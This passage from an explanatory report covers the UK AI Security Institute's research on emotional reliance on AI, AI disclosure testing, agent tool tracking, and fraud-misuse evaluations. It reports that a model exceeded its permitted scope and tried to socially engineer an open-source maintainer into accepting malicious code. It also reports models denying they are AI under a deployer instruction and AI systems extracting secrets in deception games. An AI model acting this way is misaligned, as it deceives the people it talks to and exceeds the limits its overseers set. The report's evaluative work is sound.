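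Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, avoided that problem by randomly assigning 625 active ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either fourteen days or one. The longer break slightly reduced loneliness, and the difference remained two weeks after people resumed using AI. Most participants used AI mainly for work and other practical tasks, and without it some asked other people for help. Losing time with other people may therefore matter as much as becoming attached to an AI, and a study of companionship alone would miss that effect. However, participants knew they had given up AI, and some may have made a point of seeing friends.

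### How many people use AI for emotional support

The Institute also used the sign-up survey for the four-week trial to estimate how common emotional use is. Among the 2,028 respondents, recruited to match the UK census on age, gender and race, 33% had used AI for companionship, emotional support or social interaction in the past year, with 8% doing so weekly and 4% daily. Most of these users used general-purpose products such as ChatGPT, and only 5% used an app built for companionship.

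Sampling error on the 33% is about 2 points either way. A larger worry is that respondents came from Prolific, a paid-survey website, and people who earn money online may use AI more than other people do. In this sample, heavy AI users were 11 times as likely to have sought emotional support from it.

The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* added evidence on how people react when an AI companion becomes unavailable. Researchers tracked a Reddit forum of about 2.5 million members devoted to CharacterAI, an app for talking to invented characters. The forum normally received about 33 posts an hour, but during one outage it received roughly 1,000 an hour. Many posts described anxiety, low mood or restlessness, and some people wrote that they had lost sleep or neglected their responsibilities.

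Neither finding shows that AI harmed anyone. The survey counted users but didn't measure how the use affected them, so its 33% doesn't distinguish a lonely person who finds comfort in a chatbot from one who withdraws from friends because of it. The outage very probably caused the surge in posts, since nobody chose its timing. But people who didn't mind the outage had no reason to post, and 1,000 posts could come from at most 0.04% of the forum's members. Users of a game or an email service also complain when it fails, so a comparison with such an outage would help show what is special about companions. Distress at losing the system is part of the definition of emotional dependence, so the posts suggest that some people are dependent, but they can't show how many, or whether those people would have been happier without the app.

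### Influence that users do not notice

An AI may also influence users without their knowledge, for instance by passing for a person. Gausen described Institute research on deception in which 16,000 people played social deduction games, where players try to uncover a secret through conversation. Participants had an incentive to withhold information if they were talking to an AI, but Gausen reported that AI systems were "superhuman" at extracting it. She gave no success rates in her talk, and a secret in a game is less risky to reveal than a bank password. Still, participants in the four-week trial felt fairly comfortable sharing personal information, averaging 68 out of 100 across all versions of the model.

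The Institute has also seen a model try to manipulate someone outside such a game. AISI reports that in the summer of 2026, a model working on a cyber-security challenge went beyond its permitted scope and used social engineering on the maintainer of an open-source project to try to get malicious code into it. A single incident can't show how often this happens.

In September 2024, AISI published a study of whether people want AI to be more human-like. Kirk and colleagues put similar questions to the 3,534 people in their two studies before any conversation took place, and classed 56% as enthusiasts and 44% as sceptics. Such answers are useful for setting rules, but they are a limited guide to welfare, since people's ratings of the same model changed within a month in the trial.

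Whether an AI should admit to being an AI is less disputed, and laws in the EU and California already require disclosure. Earlier in 2026, Gausen, Wallbridge and colleagues tested six models with 20 ways of asking whether they were AI, in *Disclosure By Design*. For *RealityTest* (2026), a larger benchmark from the Institute, researchers first asked 784 people in 49 countries how they would find out whether they were talking to an AI, and collected 3,152 questions in five languages. Only 31% of the responses were direct questions, which could offend a real match on a dating site. Other people asked whether the speaker was married, or suggested a video call.

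The benchmark gives a model a role, such as a bank's customer service agent, then asks it one of the collected questions. Another model grades the reply as a clear admission of being an AI, an evasion or a claim to be human. The main results cover only direct questions, where the right answer is least open to dispute. The rate of clear admissions ranged from 8% to 92% among 17 text models and from 10% to 57% among six speech models. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 had the highest rate. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 had a rate of 86%, and its older GPT-4o had a rate of 13%.

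In text, the wording of the question accounted for 26% of the variation in disclosure, compared with 18% for the choice of model. A benchmark built on a few researcher-written questions could therefore rank models wrongly. Instructions from the company that deploys a model also affected disclosure. When the researchers added the sentence "Never say you are AI" to the prompts of the best-performing models, disclosure fell to between 3% and 27%. Claude Opus 4.6 dropped from nearly 90% without a role to below 5%. A good score before release therefore doesn't guarantee that a product someone else builds on the model will disclose that it is AI. *RealityTest* also does not measure whether users believe the denials or come to harm.

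### Which tests fit before a release

The methods differ greatly in how long they take and whether they need a product that people already use.

| Method | What it needs | When it can run |
|---|---|---|
| *RealityTest* | Stored questions and an automated grader | Before release |
| Automated score for relationship-seeking | 100 prompts and an automated grader | Before release |
| Social deduction game | Participants for a short session | Before release, if recruitment and ethics approval are ready |
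| Four-week trial | A month of daily conversations | Before release only with unusually long access |
| Survey of emotional use, outage analysis | A product in wide use | After release |

Ibrahim and colleagues suggested that once a trial has linked a model's behaviour to an effect on people, evaluators can save time by testing later models for the behaviour alone. Kirk and colleagues did part of this by scoring 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 for relationship-seeking. The scores rose by almost one point a year on a ten-point scale, and the median model of 2025 matched their Llama at λ = 0.28. Attachment in the trial peaked at λ = 0.5 and was lower at the warmest setting, so if models keep getting warmer, they will first approach the point of greatest attachment.

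A developer could place an unreleased model on the same curve in an afternoon. But the curve comes from one Llama model, which is much smaller than the leading systems. Another model with the same score might affect people differently. The score is also based on one reply to each prompt, so it would miss any behaviour that appears only after weeks of conversation.

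## Tracking AI in use and preparing for harm

In May 2024, the Ada Lovelace Institute argued in *Safety first?* that AISI's testing was failing to give appropriate assurance that AI systems are safe. Among other problems, it said, developers can train a model on the test questions, and small changes to a product after testing can undo its safety features. Its most basic objection, which would apply even to perfect tests, was that safety depends on where and how people use a system, so a test of GPT-4 reveals very little about the safety of an app built on GPT-4.

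The Ada Lovelace Institute recommended that AISI work with sector regulators to test products, such as AI tools the government was piloting, in particular settings. It also wanted Parliament to give AISI and the regulators legal powers to demand access to models and block unsafe releases.

Suppose a bank's customers use an AI agent that moves their savings when it reads bad news about the bank. Before release, an evaluator can check whether the agent understands the news and transfers the right amount. But if a million customers use the same agent, it could start a bank run, because copies of one model tend to react to the same news in the same way. The danger depends on how many customers use the agent, whether they let it move money without asking, and what other people's agents do. Researchers can simulate the scenario before release, but they have to guess these factors.

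### The resilience programme and its grants

The Societal Resilience team published its plan for studying such risks in July 2025, in the AI Security Institute's *Navigating the uncharted*. It looked for risks that current or near-term frontier AI makes possible, that could cause serious harm, and that the team could feasibly track and reduce. It started with four:

- **Critical overreliance:** operators of energy grids, supply chains or telecoms networks come to depend on AI for critical decisions, so its errors could cause accidents or widespread failures.
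- **Emotional dependence:** the team saw young and vulnerable people as particularly at risk.
- **Fraud and crime:** criminals use AI to run more convincing scams, faster and on a larger scale.
- **Financial instability:** interconnected decisions by AI agents make markets more volatile and could lead to crashes or shortages of cash.

For each risk, the team planned to map who uses AI and for what, including unapproved uses. It would then assess which groups and systems are most vulnerable, build indicators to track the risk over time, and test possible remedies.

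It is sensible for a small team to choose only risks it can feasibly track, but this favours risks that leave public data. Developers publish tools for AI agents openly, so anyone can count them, but a grid operator who stops checking an AI's recommendations leaves no public trace. *Updates on AISI's work*, the AI Security Institute's list of its posts, included none devoted to critical overreliance by the end of October 2026.

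AISI also pays outside researchers to study how AI affects society. In April 2025, AISI's *Strengthening AI resilience* announced 20 systemic safety grants of up to £200,000 each. More than 300 teams had applied. External reviewers shortlisted 82 applications, an expert panel assessed them, and AISI made the final choice.

Several of the projects study AI in a particular setting, as the Ada Lovelace Institute had urged. The research centre of the Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator, co-leads a project on high-hazard industries. Others cover clinical care, judicial decisions and local government. A project at the University of Nottingham is developing ways to investigate AI incidents and learn from them. Two others examine how AI agents compete and cooperate.

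The announcement promised "crucial insights" within 12 months. Eighteen months later, the Institute's list of posts had no summary of the results, and no results from the Challenge Fund, a separate scheme that finances work on the four priorities. The grant holders may have published papers, but without a summary it is hard to tell whether the money changed how any hospital or court uses AI. The same problem affects UK policy more widely. *Ada Lovelace Institute calls for stronger measurement of public sector AI governance* (Horton, 2026) reported the think tank's warning that the government still had no way to measure whether its oversight of AI was working.

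### Counting the tools that let agents act

The Institute has published more detailed tracking of AI agents. An agent can only do what its tools allow, and many tools come in MCP servers, which are connectors that follow an open standard called the Model Context Protocol. A payment company's server might have one tool for reading a balance and another for sending money. Many developers publish their servers, so researchers can study them without asking companies for data.

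For its December 2025 trends report, the AI Security Institute collected 27,899 listings from GitHub and two other sources and found over 1,000 servers related to finance. The researchers used a language model to sort these into five levels of autonomy based on their descriptions and tools, and validated the model with human review. Servers at the top two levels let an agent take actions such as transfers and trades. Between December 2024 and July 2025, a growing share of new servers reached the higher levels, with the sharpest rise between June and July.

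The report's summary concluded that AI agents were "being increasingly entrusted with high-stakes activities such as asset transfers". The data don't establish this because they show only what developers published each month, which could include hundreds of trading tools by hobbyists that nobody ever runs. The Institute also noted that it had not checked whether the servers could do what their publishers claimed.

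*How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) came closer to measuring use by adding download counts. Stein, a researcher at the Institute and the University of Oxford, identified 19,388 working listings with 177,436 tools, published between November 2024 and February 2026. Download figures were available for about a fifth of the servers. Stein used a language model to classify each tool by whether it lets an agent read data, reason about it or act on something outside itself, such as by editing a file or sending an email.

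| Measure | Early figure | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Action tools, share of downloads | 27% (November 2024) | 65% |
| Action tools, share of downloads from registered companies' servers | 21% (November 2024) | 71% |
| General-purpose tools, share of downloads | 41% (November 2024) | 50% |
| Servers that can make payments | 47 (January 2025) | 1,578 |
| New servers with signs of AI help in writing them | 6% (January 2025) | 62% |

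The mix of tools that developers downloaded differed from the mix that was published. Only 36% of published tools could act, so counting tools alone would have understated how much developers wanted agents that act. It would also have overstated their interest in finance. Finance and business management made up 18% of published tools, but servers for that work received only 5% of downloads, while software and IT servers received 90%.

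The growth in payment servers looks less dramatic beside the growth of everything else:

growth in payment servers = 1,578 ÷ 47 ≈ 34-fold

growth in all public tools = 177,436 ÷ 4,888 ≈ 36-fold

Both figures cover January 2025 to February 2026. The comparison is rough because one figure counts servers and the other counts tools, but it gives no sign that payments grew unusually fast. Stein also described finance as an outlier, with more action tools than expected for occupations where decisions have such serious consequences. However, the curve used to set that expectation explained only about 3% of the variation between occupations, so a large gap from it is weak evidence that finance is unusual.

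Even downloads measure use imperfectly. They count installations, and Stein credited each one to every tool on the server, so someone who installs a payment server only to check a balance also counts as a user of its transfer tool. Setting up a coding agent on a new virtual machine can add a download, while switching on a ready-made connector in a chatbot usually adds none. Stein warned that the figures may mainly show what developers are trying out. He checked them against Smithery, a registry that records uses of its servers, including some that run remotely. IT tools accounted for 80% of uses there, compared with 90% of downloads, so downloads somewhat overstate programmers' share.

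The method may also become less useful for two reasons, both of which Stein acknowledged. First, an agent that can control a web browser can pay a bill on an ordinary website without any payment server. As more people use such general-purpose tools, a count of specialised tools becomes less informative about finance or any other sector. Second, agents may start to write tools as they need them and never publish them.

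Public listings may still give early warning of what ordinary users will have later. A developer published an unofficial Google Calendar server in December 2024, four months before Anthropic built a calendar connection into its chatbot and eight months before OpenAI did.

This monitoring is part of a collaboration with the Bank of England, which supervises banks, so it partly meets the Ada Lovelace Institute's call for work with regulators. But to judge the risk of a bank run, the Bank would need to know what share of transactions agents make, whether they tend to act at once, and how much of this the system can absorb. Stein left those questions to future work.

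### Which effects the Institute leaves out

In the trends report, the AI Security Institute said it focuses on impacts "closely coupled with capability progress" rather than "more diffuse economic or environmental effects". There is a good case for this boundary, because the Institute gets early access to new models and employs people who know how to test them, which helps most when a new ability creates a new risk. Wages and electricity use also depend on investment, prices and government policy, and economists and statisticians already study them. Studying every effect of AI would leave the Institute's small technical staff less time for each one.

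But the Institute's own findings fit the boundary poorly. In its persuasion trials, a commercial model's size poorly predicted how persuasive it was. In the four-week trial, people's attachment to the same model varied with how warm the researchers had made it. Both effects depend heavily on how a company trains and presents its product, and less clearly on how capable the model is. Effects on jobs arguably fit the boundary better, since an AI that can do more of someone's work is more likely to change their job.

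Leaving out diffuse effects could also mean missing the largest effects. Diffuse effects are harder to study because they have many causes, but they are no less important. Data held by companies could make some of them easier to measure, which is one reason the Ada Lovelace Institute wanted powers to demand estimates of the energy and water that models use.

The Institute has not kept strictly to the boundary on economic effects. Its May 2025 research agenda already included threats to economic stability from changes in the labour market. In February 2026, less than two months after the trends report, the Institute published a study of workplace productivity.

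### A trial of productivity at work

The AI Security Institute's *AI and the future of work* describes a pilot study for the government's new AI and the Future of Work Unit. Researchers chose four activities common to many occupations and designed a task for each that needed no specialist knowledge. They recruited 500 people through Prolific, assigned the tasks at random, and gave a randomly chosen group access to a leading language model from early 2025. Automated graders scored the work, and people graded a sample as a check.

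The table shows the effect of access to AI. A dash means that the difference was not statistically significant.

| Activity | Quality | Time taken | Points per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring processes or surroundings | +22% | – | – |
| Drafting and specifying technical equipment | +23% | – | – |
| Organising, planning and prioritising | – | – | – |
| Interpreting information for others | – | −42% | +102% |
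| All four tasks | +25% | – | +61% |

Points per minute is the quality score divided by the time taken. A score of 10 after five minutes therefore counts the same as a score of 20 after ten, although half a plan is often less than half as useful as a complete one.

The Institute may have been premature in suggesting that AI did not help with planning because models are weaker at open-ended, subjective work. The overall gain in quality, 25%, is higher than the gain on either of the tasks with a significant result, so the estimates for the other two tasks must have been positive on average, and fairly large, but too uncertain to rule out chance. If each person did one task, there were only about 60 people in each group. Human and automated graders also agreed least on the planning task, and inconsistent grading makes a real effect harder to detect.

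The same caution applies to time. If all the estimates come from the same participants, a 25% gain in quality and a 61% gain in points per minute imply that people with AI took about 22% less time:

time with AI ÷ time without AI = 1.25 ÷ 1.61 ≈ 0.78

The Institute called the results preliminary and said that the sample was too small for precise estimates. AI may therefore have saved some time, even though the difference in time was not significant.

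The four activities occur in all 412 UK occupational groups, but the Institute could not say whether faster or better work on individual tasks would make whole occupations more productive. Effects on employment are even harder to infer, because an employer whose staff write reports in half the time might cut jobs, take on more work or ask for longer reports.

This topic therefore includes both coupled and diffuse effects. Evaluators could repeat the trial with a new model before its release, but effects on hiring appear only after employers have adopted the model. The Institute plans to add more activities and to test how well agents do the tasks with minimal human help.

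### Testing help with fraud

Fraud risks can also be partly tested before a model's release. In February 2026, the AI Security Institute's *An evaluation framework for AI misuse in fraud and cybercrime* reported tests of 14 text-based models in three scenarios covering romance scams, impersonation of a chief executive, and identity theft. The researchers simulated criminals with different levels of skill, from non-technical individuals to organised groups. Each made a series of requests, as a real criminal might.

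Graders used criteria the team had developed with law-enforcement experts. They judged whether each answer contained material ready to use in a fraud, and whether it gathered relevant information better than a basic web search would. Across more than 20,000 evaluations, 88.5% of answers scored low on the first measure and 67.5% scored low on the second. Between 5% and 7% looked ready to use or showed specialist insight.

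These averages understate the risk, because a criminal can choose the most helpful model. Almost all of the worst answers came from open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, with their safety training weakened or removed. Closed models with their safeguards intact consistently refused harmful requests. Larger and newer models were not generally more helpful to the simulated criminals, which is further evidence that some of the impacts AISI studies do not closely track capability.

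A developer can use this kind of test before release to check whether a model refuses to help with fraud. For an open-weight model, evaluators would also have to test a version without safeguards, because other people remove them after release.

The framework also measured only part of the risk. It did not cover images, audio or video, and MLex's *UK testing finds text-based AI models offer little help for fraud, cybercrime* (2026) noted that the framework left out agentic tools. It graded the quality of help but not how much more fraud a criminal could attempt with that help. A scam message no better than a person could write may still do more harm if AI sends it to a hundred times as many people. Losses also depend on whether victims believe the messages and whether banks stop the payments.

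### The debate over legal powers

The resilience programme did not address the Ada Lovelace Institute's demand for legal powers. AISI still had none in November 2026, when Cavanaugh and Camilleri wrote that granting them would require legislation. They thought AISI should do more beyond pre-release testing. It could, for example, help private firms become trusted evaluators or develop ways to identify AI agents and trace what they do. But they advised it not to become a research funder, although it runs grant schemes.

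A day later, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) identified ten gaps in the UK's framework for AI safety. These included no legal powers to obtain models or to restrict or halt their deployment, and no duty to report incidents.

The government had begun to act by then. In October, the AI minister promised to "legislate wherever necessary" (Narayan 2026, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*). Later that month, *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith 2026) reported that the government had proposed a new clause for the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would give it broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their platforms.

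The Ada Lovelace Institute based its case for regulatory powers partly on medicine, where regulators can refuse to approve a drug. But it also noted that regulators know fairly well how people will use a drug and cannot know this for a general-purpose model. A decision to block such a model would rest on the kind of test that, by the institute's own argument, reveals little about safety in use. The comparison works better for products with a defined purpose, such as an AI system for reading scans, which a health regulator could assess much as it assesses other medical devices.

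Enforcement is also difficult. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee noted that most developers of the most advanced models have their headquarters in the United States or China, beyond the UK's jurisdiction, and that open-weight models are difficult to control once released. The Ada Lovelace Institute proposed making access a condition of operating in the UK, a market of nearly 70 million people. This would give the UK some leverage over companies that sell there, but little over a developer that puts a model online for anyone to download.

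The power to test new models would do little to help track AI after release. Stein could count public tools without any company's permission, but he had no record of what agents did once people had installed them. Developers, software platforms and payment companies hold much of that information. A duty to report incidents would fill part of the gap, especially for fraud, where existing reports often do not specify which model the criminals used.
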